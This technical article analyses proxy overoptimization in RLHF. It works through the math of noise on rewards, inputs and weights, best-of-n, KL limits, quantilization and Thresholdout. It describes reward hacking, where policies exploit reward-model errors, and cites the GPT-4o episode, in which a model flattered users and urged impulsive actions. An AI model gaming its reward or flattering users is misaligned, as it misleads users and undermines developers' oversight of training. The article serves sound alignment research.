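# Noise injection and limited optimizer capacity as remedies for proxy overoptimization

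## Two remedies for overfitting and the curve they are meant to flatten

Proxy overoptimization can occur when people train or select a system using an imperfect measure of what they want. At first the score and the intended outcome improve together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the outcome gets worse. The idea comes from Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated for monetary policy and which most people now quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

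Overfitting is similar to proxy overoptimization but better understood: a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Two standard remedies are noise, meaning random changes to a model's inputs, weights or internal state during training, and restricted capacity, meaning a model too small to fit every quirk of the data. Both are easy to apply, and neither requires knowing what is wrong with the measure, which makes them appealing to try on imperfect measures in general.

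### A proxy, a policy and a reward model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and got the reply "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the primary signal.

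A thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable score that developers optimize in place of what they want. What they want, the true objective, is something like an answer that serves the user well, and users can like an answer that does them no good. The policy is the system under optimization, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The base policy is that rule before any optimization against the proxy. (The episode illustrates the terms better than it illustrates the rise and fall. OpenAI had altered the reward itself, so this was not simply one fixed proxy pushed too far.)

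Developers usually put a reward model between the ratings and the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer a person will prefer. The reward model can then score any answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy step by step so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward model is now the proxy for the true objective. It imitates the raters imperfectly, and the raters' choices in a controlled setting only approximate what users need. Lambert lists some of the results, including verbose, confident answers that score well without helping anyone and rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

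Measuring true performance with human judgments is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they optimized against smaller proxy models, the gold model's score rose and then fell. A plot of true performance against the amount of optimization is called a Goodhart curve.

### Measuring the amount of optimization

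The usual yardstick for the horizontal axis is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the base policy π₀. Draw an answer y from π, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under π₀, and average over many draws:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E over y drawn from π of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy is at zero. If a policy keeps only a set of answers to which the base policy gave a total probability of 1 percent, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, it is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base.

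Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. A much simpler optimizer leaves them untouched: draw n answers from the base policy, score them all with the reward model and keep the top one. This is best-of-n. Experimenters like it because n works as a dial, and because a short formula gives the divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10 and about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Raising n to 60,000 adds only about four more.

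*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better one almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. This condition usually holds for long free-form answers but fails for multiple-choice ones.

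### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects high scores also selects lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the system into unusual states, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
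- Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Regressional error alone need not make outcomes worse. Suppose the true value X and an independent error Z are both normally distributed around zero, and the proxy is their sum. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy score s has an expected true value of s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, expected true value rises by half of any increase in proxy score. At any positive score, the expected true value is lower than the score, but it keeps rising as the score rises.

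Their gold scores did fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal failure. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, a reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the same problem as a distribution shift, in which harder optimization makes the policy produce more of the styles, lengths and formats that were rare among the labelled examples, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

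### The remedies carried over

In the November 2022 blog post *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, which says that effectively optimizing a measure makes the thing it measures worse, and often much worse than if nobody had optimized at all. Overfitting shows the same pattern, so he argued that its remedies might transfer to exams, markets, elections and AI.

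He suggested adding noise by having competitive schools admit applicants through a lottery weighted by rank, and by having securities exchanges randomly shift the timing of trades by about a second. His examples of restricted capacity include a ten-person limit on lobbying groups and a cap on the parameters or training compute of any AI system. He offered these as ideas to play with and conceded that not all of them were good. He also listed better proxies, penalties on unusual behaviour, and early stopping, which he rates as the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting.

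To demonstrate the effect of capacity, he fitted three models, each mapping one number x to another number y, to the same 10 points. The model with 4 parameters was too weak to pass through the points but followed their trend smoothly. The model with 10 parameters passed through every point but swung to extreme values everywhere else, so it would have predicted new points very badly. The model with 10,000 parameters also passed through every point but ran smoothly in between. With 10 parameters, there is generally only one exact fit to 10 points, while with 10,000 there are infinitely many, and training found a smooth one.

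The middle-sized model did worst in the demonstration, so the analogy supports stronger optimizers as much as weaker ones. Sohl-Dickstein lists two remedies, making the model smaller and making it much bigger, and remarks that the second works surprisingly well in machine learning. But he calls it a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals, and he adds in a footnote that the bigger-model remedy may not comfort people worried about misaligned AI.

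### Where the analogy breaks

The 10 points in that demonstration were correct, but there were too few of them. Gao and colleagues observe that overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. But not every case of Goodhart's law is overfitting. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where training accuracy and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data, from overoptimization, where the policy does get better at the proxy but the metric "was never quite right".

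If raters like long answers somewhat too much, a reward model trained on a thousand of their comparisons will have random errors plus a bias towards length. With a billion comparisons, the random errors will mostly disappear, but the model will reproduce the bias more faithfully. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalizes this by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part can come to dominate the selection as optimization gets more aggressive.

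Real reward models have both kinds of error. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the kind that more data can remove shrinks slowly. In the paper's mathematical model, true rewards are independent normal draws, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from the base. The best achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimization, and optimizing further risks doing harm.

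They tested the dependence on M using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a gold model of 70 billion, and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in M explained 57 percent. Plain log M did almost as well as √log M. If the law holds, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

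In all experiments of this design, the gold model both labels the training comparisons and judges the outcome, so the raters are right by construction. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because it leaves out a further source of overoptimization, the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Such experiments study how a reward model fails to match its labels, which is the part of the problem closest to overfitting. If noise or restricted capacity fails even there, the analogy with overfitting is weak. A success would still leave the remedy's effect with biased raters unknown.

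Engineers choose the amount of noise or the size of a model by checking performance on held-out data. Held-out data from the same raters can reveal a reward model's random errors. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. But both halves share any biases the raters have, so this check cannot detect them.

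The other difference is that RLHF has two models whose capacity can be restricted, the reward model and the optimizer, while ordinary curve fitting has one. Shrinking the reward model is probably a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant list an oversimplified proxy among the causes of extremal failure. Their example is a low-degree polynomial that fits well in the observed range but poorly as soon as selection moves outside it. To help, a capacity restriction has to apply to the optimizer.

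### Changing the curve, or moving less far along it

Suppose someone adds noise to a training run and finds that true performance after a fixed number of steps is higher than it was without the noise. The noise may have made the proxy harder to exploit, or it may only have slowed optimization, so that the run had not yet reached the part of the curve where true performance declines.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n makes the difference easy to see. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

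R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The peak is at d = α/2β and has height α²/4β. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak height is 1.25, at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which best-of-n reaches with n of about 1,400. The gain falls to zero at 25 nats.

Flattening the curve means getting more true performance from the same amount of optimization. A remedy that halves β, for example, doubles the peak true reward from 1.25 to 2.5 and moves the peak from 6.25 nats to 25. At 6.25 nats, true reward rises from 1.25 to 1.88.

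A remedy could halve the speed of training and do nothing else. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. They fitted reinforcement learning with a slightly different formula, but the argument is the same. If d grows by 0.025 per step in the untreated run, true reward changes as follows.

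| Training step | Untreated | Half the speed | Half of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 2.34 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

At step 200 the slow run scores 1.25 and the untreated run scores zero. But the untreated run reached the same peak of 1.25 at step 100, and the slow run will also fall to zero by step 400. Plotted against KL, the two runs lie on one curve. Plots against training steps can mislead because a lower learning rate, noisy gradients or a weaker optimizer can all stretch the curve to the right, which looks like a cure when runs are compared at a fixed step.

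Slowing optimization still has some value because it leaves more time to stop near the peak of the curve. Early stopping achieves the same thing with less computation, but both require some measurement of the true objective to locate the peak.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get a similar result, and because a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing either score. Random changes to a model's weights can add this kind of drift, so a noisy run may look worse at equal KL even if it exploits the proxy no more than a run without noise.

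Comparing peak heights also helps, because a change of speed alone cannot raise the peak, whatever the horizontal axis measures. Another useful comparison is true reward at equal proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted this, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike than on the KL plot, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

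## What mathematics predicts for added noise

Developers can add noise to the reward, the choice among outputs, the policy's actions, a model's inputs or weights, or the results of a test. The effect depends mainly on whether the noise passes through a nonlinear step, such as picking the highest score, before the optimizer averages over it. If it does, the noise has a lasting effect, though not always a useful one. Otherwise, it averages out.

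### Noise on the reward

Suppose a developer adds a random number ξ to every reward before the learning algorithm receives it. Each ξ is a fresh draw, and its average is zero for every output y. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and averages add:

E[r(y) + ξ] = E[r(y)] + E[ξ] = E[r(y)]

Every policy therefore has the same expected reward with the noise as without it, so the policy that maximizes the proxy does not change, including any exploits it uses. This also holds for tasks with many steps, because the total reward is a sum.

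Added noise slows learning but doesn't flatten the Goodhart curve. If an algorithm tries each of two outputs N times to find out which scores higher, its estimate of the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2/N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ therefore requires four times as many trials for the same accuracy.

The noise has to be redrawn each time an output is scored. If the developer draws ξ once for each output and keeps it, it never averages out and becomes a permanent error in the proxy. Optimization will then favour the outputs whose errors raise their scores the most.

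A related method is to pick one of several reward models at random to score each output. If the policy has no information about which one is in use, its expected reward is the average of their scores, so it is optimizing that average. Averaging can help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models in an ensemble mitigates reward hacking. But a developer can get this benefit without the extra noise by computing the average directly. If one reward model stays in use for a whole episode and early rewards reveal which one it is, a policy can learn a separate exploit for each model.

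Averaging also gives weak protection against an exploit that works on only one model. If three reward models score an honest answer 2, 2 and 2 and an exploit 9, 0 and 0, the exploit has the higher average (3 versus 2) despite its lower minimum (0 versus 2). *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) similarly distinguishes maximizing average reward over many randomized environments from maximizing reward in the worst one.

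### Noise on the choice of output

Best-of-n uses a single score per output, so noise on the scores does not average out. The earlier Gaussian model can show the effect of this noise. In that model, the proxy score P is a normally distributed true value X plus an independent normal error Z. If X and Z each have a variance of 1, P has a variance of 2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-1,000 picks an output with an average proxy score of 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. By the shrinkage formula that Gao and colleagues derived, the output's average true value is half of this, or 2.29.

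Adding independent noise of variance 2 to each score before picking the highest gives noisy scores with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2. The highest noisy score averages 3.24 × 2 = 6.48. True value contributes a quarter of the variance, so the pick's true value averages a quarter of 6.48, or 1.62. The proxy score contributes half of the variance, so the pick's proxy score averages 3.24.

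The noise cuts the true gain from 2.29 to 1.62 and the proxy gain from 4.58 to 3.24, so the true gain is still half the proxy gain. A noise-free best-of-56 search gives the same reduced gains with 944 fewer draws. Raising the true gain back to 2.29 with the noise still on would take about 250,000 draws.

Let f(p) be the average true value of outputs whose proxy score is p. Any rule that selects on proxy scores alone, with or without independent noise, gets an average true value of E[f(P)], where P is the proxy score of the selected output. Noise changes the distribution of P but not f. A better proxy can change f. For example, averaging four reward models with independent errors of variance 1 cuts the error variance to a quarter, and best-of-1,000 selection on that average gains 2.90 in average true value.

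With purely regressional error, true value f rises linearly with the proxy score p, so there is no overoptimization for noise to correct. Suppose instead that f(p) = p − p²/6, which peaks at p = 3 and then falls.

| Search | Mean proxy score of the pick | Variance of that score | True value if f(p) = p/2 | True value if f(p) = p − p²/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000, no noise | 4.58 | 0.25 | 2.29 | 1.04 |
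| Best-of-1,000, noise of variance 2 | 3.24 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| Best-of-56, no noise | 3.24 | 0.42 | 1.62 | 1.42 |

Anyone who compared only the top two rows of the last column would conclude that noise works. But the smaller search does better still, at the same mean proxy score. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If f is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, and e is extra spread that averages zero around every score P, then

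E[f(P + e)] ≤ E[f(P)]

The noisy picks are more spread out, and because f is concave, the low scores lose more than the high scores gain. For this f, the loss is exactly a sixth of the extra variance, (1.12 − 0.42)/6 ≈ 0.12.

The noisy search has moved about 2.7 nats from the base policy and best-of-56 about 3.0, because a spread-out choice stays closer to the base distribution. Noise would therefore look slightly better than it is on a KL plot. The inequality also reverses where f is convex. If true value has already dropped to a floor, picks that land even further out lose nothing more, and others may land back on the good part of the curve. Noise can thus help a search that has gone much too far, but so can a smaller n.

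The shape of the noise matters too. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, added noise to best-of-n for a different purpose, to stop the chosen outputs from leaking the preference data behind the reward model. They used Gumbel noise, which has a longer right tail than normal noise. Picking the highest score after adding Gumbel noise of scale σ is equivalent to choosing candidate i with probability

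exp(rᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/σ)

As n grows, the result approaches the policy that maximizes E[r] − σ × KL, so this noise acts as a KL penalty of weight σ. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that such a penalty affected the gold score in the same way as early stopping, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

In the Gaussian example, normal noise divides the gain by √2 at every n, but the gain keeps growing with n. Gumbel noise caps the gain: as n grows, the average error and average true value of the pick both approach 1/σ, so the noise limits true value as much as it limits error. With the curved f from the table, Gumbel selection reaches at most about 1.17 in the large-n limit, at σ = 2/3, while noise-free best-of-n peaks at about 1.42.

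What Jain and colleagues prove is a worst-case guarantee. They measure regret, the shortfall in true reward against some better target policy, and bound it by three terms plus a remainder that shrinks with n:

regret ≲ σC + ε²/σ + ε√C

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-policy outputs, and C measures how much more probable the target policy makes its answers than the base policy does. Adding noise increases the first term, because it obscures useful information in the reward, but reduces the second, because it limits overoptimization. The best compromise is σ = ε/√C, or about 0.25 when ε = 0.35 and C = 2. With σ fixed, the bound stops getting worse as n grows, whereas regret under plain best-of-n can grow roughly as ε√n.

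This helps someone who cannot choose n well, but they must choose σ instead, and the right σ depends on C, which is unknown in practice. The proof also assumes normally distributed reward errors and a very large n. With rewards between 0 and 5 and σ = 1, the bound stabilizes only beyond about 10,000 candidates. Adding noise also cannot avoid a limit that the paper takes from earlier work, which is that every method that sees only samples, their probabilities and their scores has regret of at least a quarter of ε√C in some case.

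### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more cautious kind of randomness called quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from the remaining actions in proportion to their probability under γ. At q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches zero it becomes a pure maximizer.

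The guarantee has a short proof. A quantilizer Q gives no action more than γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a) c(a) / q = E_γ[c] / q

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives two examples. Sampling from the top 10 percent has an average cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1 percent has an average cost at most 100 times as high. These bounds hold even if the cost is unknown, and they hold however badly the proxy errs because the proof does not use the proxy score.

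No other rule with this guarantee can get a higher expected proxy score. A rule that gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q would violate the bound for a cost concentrated on that action. Within that limit, giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as possible maximizes the expected score.

Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. The cost of the chosen output cannot exceed the total cost of all n draws, which averages n times the base cost. Beirami and colleagues' formula for the exact best-of-n probabilities gives the same factor. Best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the base probability of scoring no higher than y and F⁻ is the base probability of scoring strictly lower. This is at most n(F − F⁻), or n times the base probability of y. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents a bound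 on Rényi divergence that also gives a factor of n in its limiting case.

Best-of-n gets the guarantee because it looks at only n candidates. It always takes the top-scoring one, so the protection does not really come from random selection.

A cap of this kind is stricter than a limit on KL. If the base policy produces an exploit once in a million answers, a policy that produces it once in a hundred and otherwise behaves the same has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats from the base policy. Best-of-2 has a larger divergence, 0.19 nats by the usual formula, but can at most double the exploit's frequency.

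The guarantee is more useful when bad outputs are rarer. Sampling from the top 1 percent raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. But if one answer in 50 is flattering and the proxy rewards flattery, the entire top 1 percent could be flattery without violating the bound. Quantilization is therefore much better suited to preventing rare disasters than to correcting the common, mild biases of reward models.

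In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey examines which assumptions favour quantilization. He models the true objective as the proxy plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and the average loss from it under the base distribution is at most k, a quantilizer's average loss is at most k/q, and no strategy has a better worst case. If hidden losses have a known ceiling, plain maximization may be just as safe. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. Ordinary human actions might have large hidden benefits that offset their large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could amplify the harms while losing the benefits.

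Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Two separate draws from the top eighth can raise the probability of a particular pair of actions 64-fold, while one draw from the top eighth of all pairs raises it at most eightfold. A policy that quantilized each word of an answer separately would soon lose any meaningful guarantee about the whole answer.

### Entropy and KL penalties as protection against reward errors

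A policy can also learn how random to be. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(a), so the policy spreads its probability over several actions when they score about equally well. Eysenbach and Levine proved that this objective equals the worst-case expected reward over a certain set of altered reward functions. For a single choice among finitely many actions, with the bonus at weight 1, an altered reward r′ belongs to the set if

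Σₐ exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1

With two or more actions, the condition requires r′ to exceed r for every action, because every term is positive and so each has to be below 1. For two actions worth 2 and 1, raising both by 0.69 satisfies the condition, and lowering either one violates it. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) objects that a guarantee that only covers rewards higher than expected is not much use.

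Their fix is to measure randomness by KL divergence from a base policy π₀. With a uniform base policy the optimal behaviour is the same as before, because the two objectives differ only by a constant, but the guarantee now covers some decreases. Let Δ(a) = r(a) − r′(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward, and give the KL penalty a weight of 1/β. The protected set consists of all errors with

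Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, gives

β E_π[Δ] − KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[log(π₀ exp(βΔ) / π)] ≤ log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 0

so the true reward is at least the proxy reward minus KL/β. Anyone who knows that the error is in the set can read off a floor under true performance from quantities they can measure.

However, the set excludes most of the errors that make proxy overoptimization dangerous. It allows the proxy to overstate the reward of an action with base probability p by at most log(1/p)/β. With β = 1, that limit is 0.69 for an action the base policy takes half the time and 13.8 for one it takes once in a million. The condition also rules out errors that overstate reward on average under the base policy. A constant overstatement is harmless because subtracting it changes no decision, but in general an error Δ lowers the floor by (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a)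 exp(βΔ(a)). For heavy-tailed errors, where extreme overstatements are not rare enough, this quantity can be infinite, which leaves no guarantee.

In a simple example, two actions are equally likely under the base policy. The honest action's proxy score and true value are both 5, while the exploit has a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −10. With β = 1, the optimal policy still chooses the exploit more than 99 percent of the time. The proxy overstates the exploit's value by 20, but the set allows an overstatement of at most 0.69.

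Experiments by Eysenbach and Levine show benefits from learned randomness when the environment changes. In a simulated pushing task, the entropy-trained policy learned many routes to the goal and often got around a new obstacle, which the ordinary policy almost always hit. In a navigation task, adding fixed random noise to an ordinary policy also got it past a new obstacle, but sent it into penalized areas. The entropy-trained policy had learned to reduce its randomness near those areas. Their test of altered rewards is weaker evidence because it used the worst reward from the protected set. That reward equals the original reward minus log π, which is almost the quantity the algorithm maximizes in training, so the test confirms the theorem without showing that real proxies err in this way.

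### Noise on inputs and weights

Noise added to the reward averages out because it enters the average linearly. Noise added to a reward model's input first passes through a nonlinear function, so it can change the objective being optimized.

Let the proxy r(x) be a smooth function of a vector x, and add normal noise ε with mean zero and variance σ² in each direction. To second order,

r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + ∇r(x)·ε + ½ εᵀH(x)ε

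where ∇r is the slope and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The slope term averages to zero. In the last term, products of different components of ε also average to zero, while each squared component averages σ². This leaves

E[r(x + ε)] ≈ r(x) + (σ²/2) tr H(x)

where tr H, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature in all directions. At a peak the curvature is negative, so averaging over noise lowers the peak, and it lowers sharp peaks most.

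Suppose the proxy has two bell-shaped peaks along one dimension: an exploit of height 3 and width 0.1, and a good solution of height 2 and width 1, where width is the standard deviation of the bell. Smoothing multiplies the height of a peak of width w by w/√(w² + σ²). At σ = 0.3, the exploit falls to 0.95 and the good solution only to 1.92. The good solution becomes the higher peak once σ exceeds about 0.11, so noise much smaller than the exploit's width does not help. Noise can flatten the Goodhart curve in this case because the optimizer now has a different and better target.

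The benefit depends on exploits being narrow and good solutions being broad. If the exploit is widened from 0.1 to 3, it keeps a height of 2.99 under the same noise. A strange string of tokens that happens to score well may be narrow, but a preference for long answers is broad because adding or removing a sentence hardly changes the score. Smoothing will leave that preference in place. Noise would also penalize good solutions that are narrow, such as a proof or program that can fail after one small change.

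The expansion also applies to a policy's weights, with r(x) replaced by the expected proxy score at weights θ. Evolution strategies, which score randomly perturbed copies of a policy, optimize a smoothed objective of this kind, and gradient regularization uses an explicit penalty to favor similarly flat regions. But flatness in the weights depends on how the network is parameterized, as well as on its outputs. If a network is rewritten so that one weight is ten times larger and a later step divides it by ten, the outputs stay the same, but the peak becomes ten times wider in that direction, and noise of the same size lowers its average score far less. Any claim that weight noise removes exploits therefore needs evidence that exploits occupy sharper regions of the particular network's weight space.

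### Noisy answers from a reused test set

Added noise has had its clearest success on a problem very close to overfitting. Analysts repeatedly check a model on the same held-out data and use each result to improve it. After enough rounds, they have fitted the model to that data, and its score there is no longer reliable.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. Because the labels were random, no classifier could do better than 50 percent on new examples. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a threshold. It then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations in a simple vote. The resulting classifier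 scored over 63 percent on both sets.

A short calculation reproduces the size of the error. The threshold was one standard deviation of a chance correlation, or 0.01. Normal draws above one standard deviation average about 1.53 standard deviations, so each chosen attribute carries a false signal of about 0.015. The 500 signals, each negligible alone, add up to 7.6, while the random part of the vote has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The total signal is therefore 0.34 standard deviations, which makes the vote correct about 63 percent of the time.

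The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, it compares the training average with the held-out average. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

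The guarantee comes from differential privacy, the property that replacing any single example barely changes the probability of any answer. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual held-out examples cannot fit a model to their quirks. With high probability, the answers to all m queries lie within τ of the true population averages, as long as fewer than B queries overfit. The number of held-out examples needed grows as log(m)/τ² times roughly √B. The analyst can therefore make exponentially many queries in the number of held-out examples, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

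In the random-label simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, within the threshold of 0.04. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. (Both runs used normal noise and looser settings than the proof requires.)

Someone training a language model could use the same method to compare many versions against one set of human preferences without choosing a version that merely fits the random choices in that set. But like any held-out check, it cannot detect a bias that the raters share. If 70 percent of them prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, Thresholdout will keep returning a value close to 70 percent, which accurately estimates the raters' preference but does not measure which answer is better. The guarantee also assumes a fixed population, so it does not cover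 the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces under harder optimization.

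## What mathematics predicts for limited optimization

A KL budget, a small n in best-of-n and a short training run all limit how far a policy can move from the base policy. Whether such a limit helps depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors, and on whether those errors raise the scores of bad outputs.

### When a limit only costs performance

In the Gaussian model of the previous section, where true value and error are independent and each has variance 1, true value rises by half of any increase in proxy score. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can raise its average proxy score by at most 2√K, and so its true value by at most √K. The maximum gain in true value is 2 with a budget of 4 nats and 4 with a budget of 16 nats. Because this maximum keeps rising with the budget, any cut in the budget lowers it.

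Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this holds for many other distributions. Suppose the proxy is the sum of a true value with no upper limit and an independent error whose tail is thinner than exponential, meaning that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. If a designer keeps only outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold, raising the threshold raises their average true value without limit.

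The table shows why the tail matters. It compares an output with a true value of 1 to one with a true value of 0, listing how many times more likely the better output is to score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (tail ∝ t^−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

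Raising the threshold increasingly favours the better output when errors are normal, but with exponential errors its advantage stays the same, so true value levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated this plateau for true values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The selected outputs have an average true value of about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, but 0.58 if it averages 1, which is only slightly above the 0.5 average for unselected outputs.

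El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this plateau a weak Goodhart's law. Proxy and true value no longer correlate among the selected outputs, and further optimization is useless. In the strong version, the correlation turns negative and further optimization does harm. With normal errors, the correlation also shrinks towards zero, very slowly, but true value keeps growing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign.

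### Heavy-tailed errors

A heavy-tailed error has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as the power law in the last column of the table does. At a threshold of 10, the better output has almost no advantage left, because nearly every output that scores that high has a huge error, and huge errors are about equally common among good and bad outputs. As the threshold rises, true value rises, peaks, and then falls back to the average of unselected outputs.

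Kwa and colleagues proved that optimizing the proxy eventually yields no gain in true value over the base policy whenever the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, much heavier than that of the true value. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is no worse than not optimizing at all.

If true value also follows a power law, the effect of selection depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail. If true value does, the highest scores come mostly from truly exceptional outputs, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger. If the error does, the proxy eventually fails, but possibly only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, strong Goodhart effects appear only when selection keeps about one output in 4 million.

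They also suggest, as a rough rule for stopping earlier, never selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, the smallest fraction allowed is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious, since it would stop at about one in 256 in the example just mentioned. It also requires knowing ρ, which means measuring the true objective on a sample.

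### Why a KL limit may not protect

A policy can make a very rare output far more common at little KL cost, as in the previous section's example of a one-in-a-million exploit. Kwa and colleagues' proof exploits this. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of outputs with errors above t to c/t. The average error rises by at least about c, and the KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log[ (c/t) / P(error > t) ]

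If the error is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

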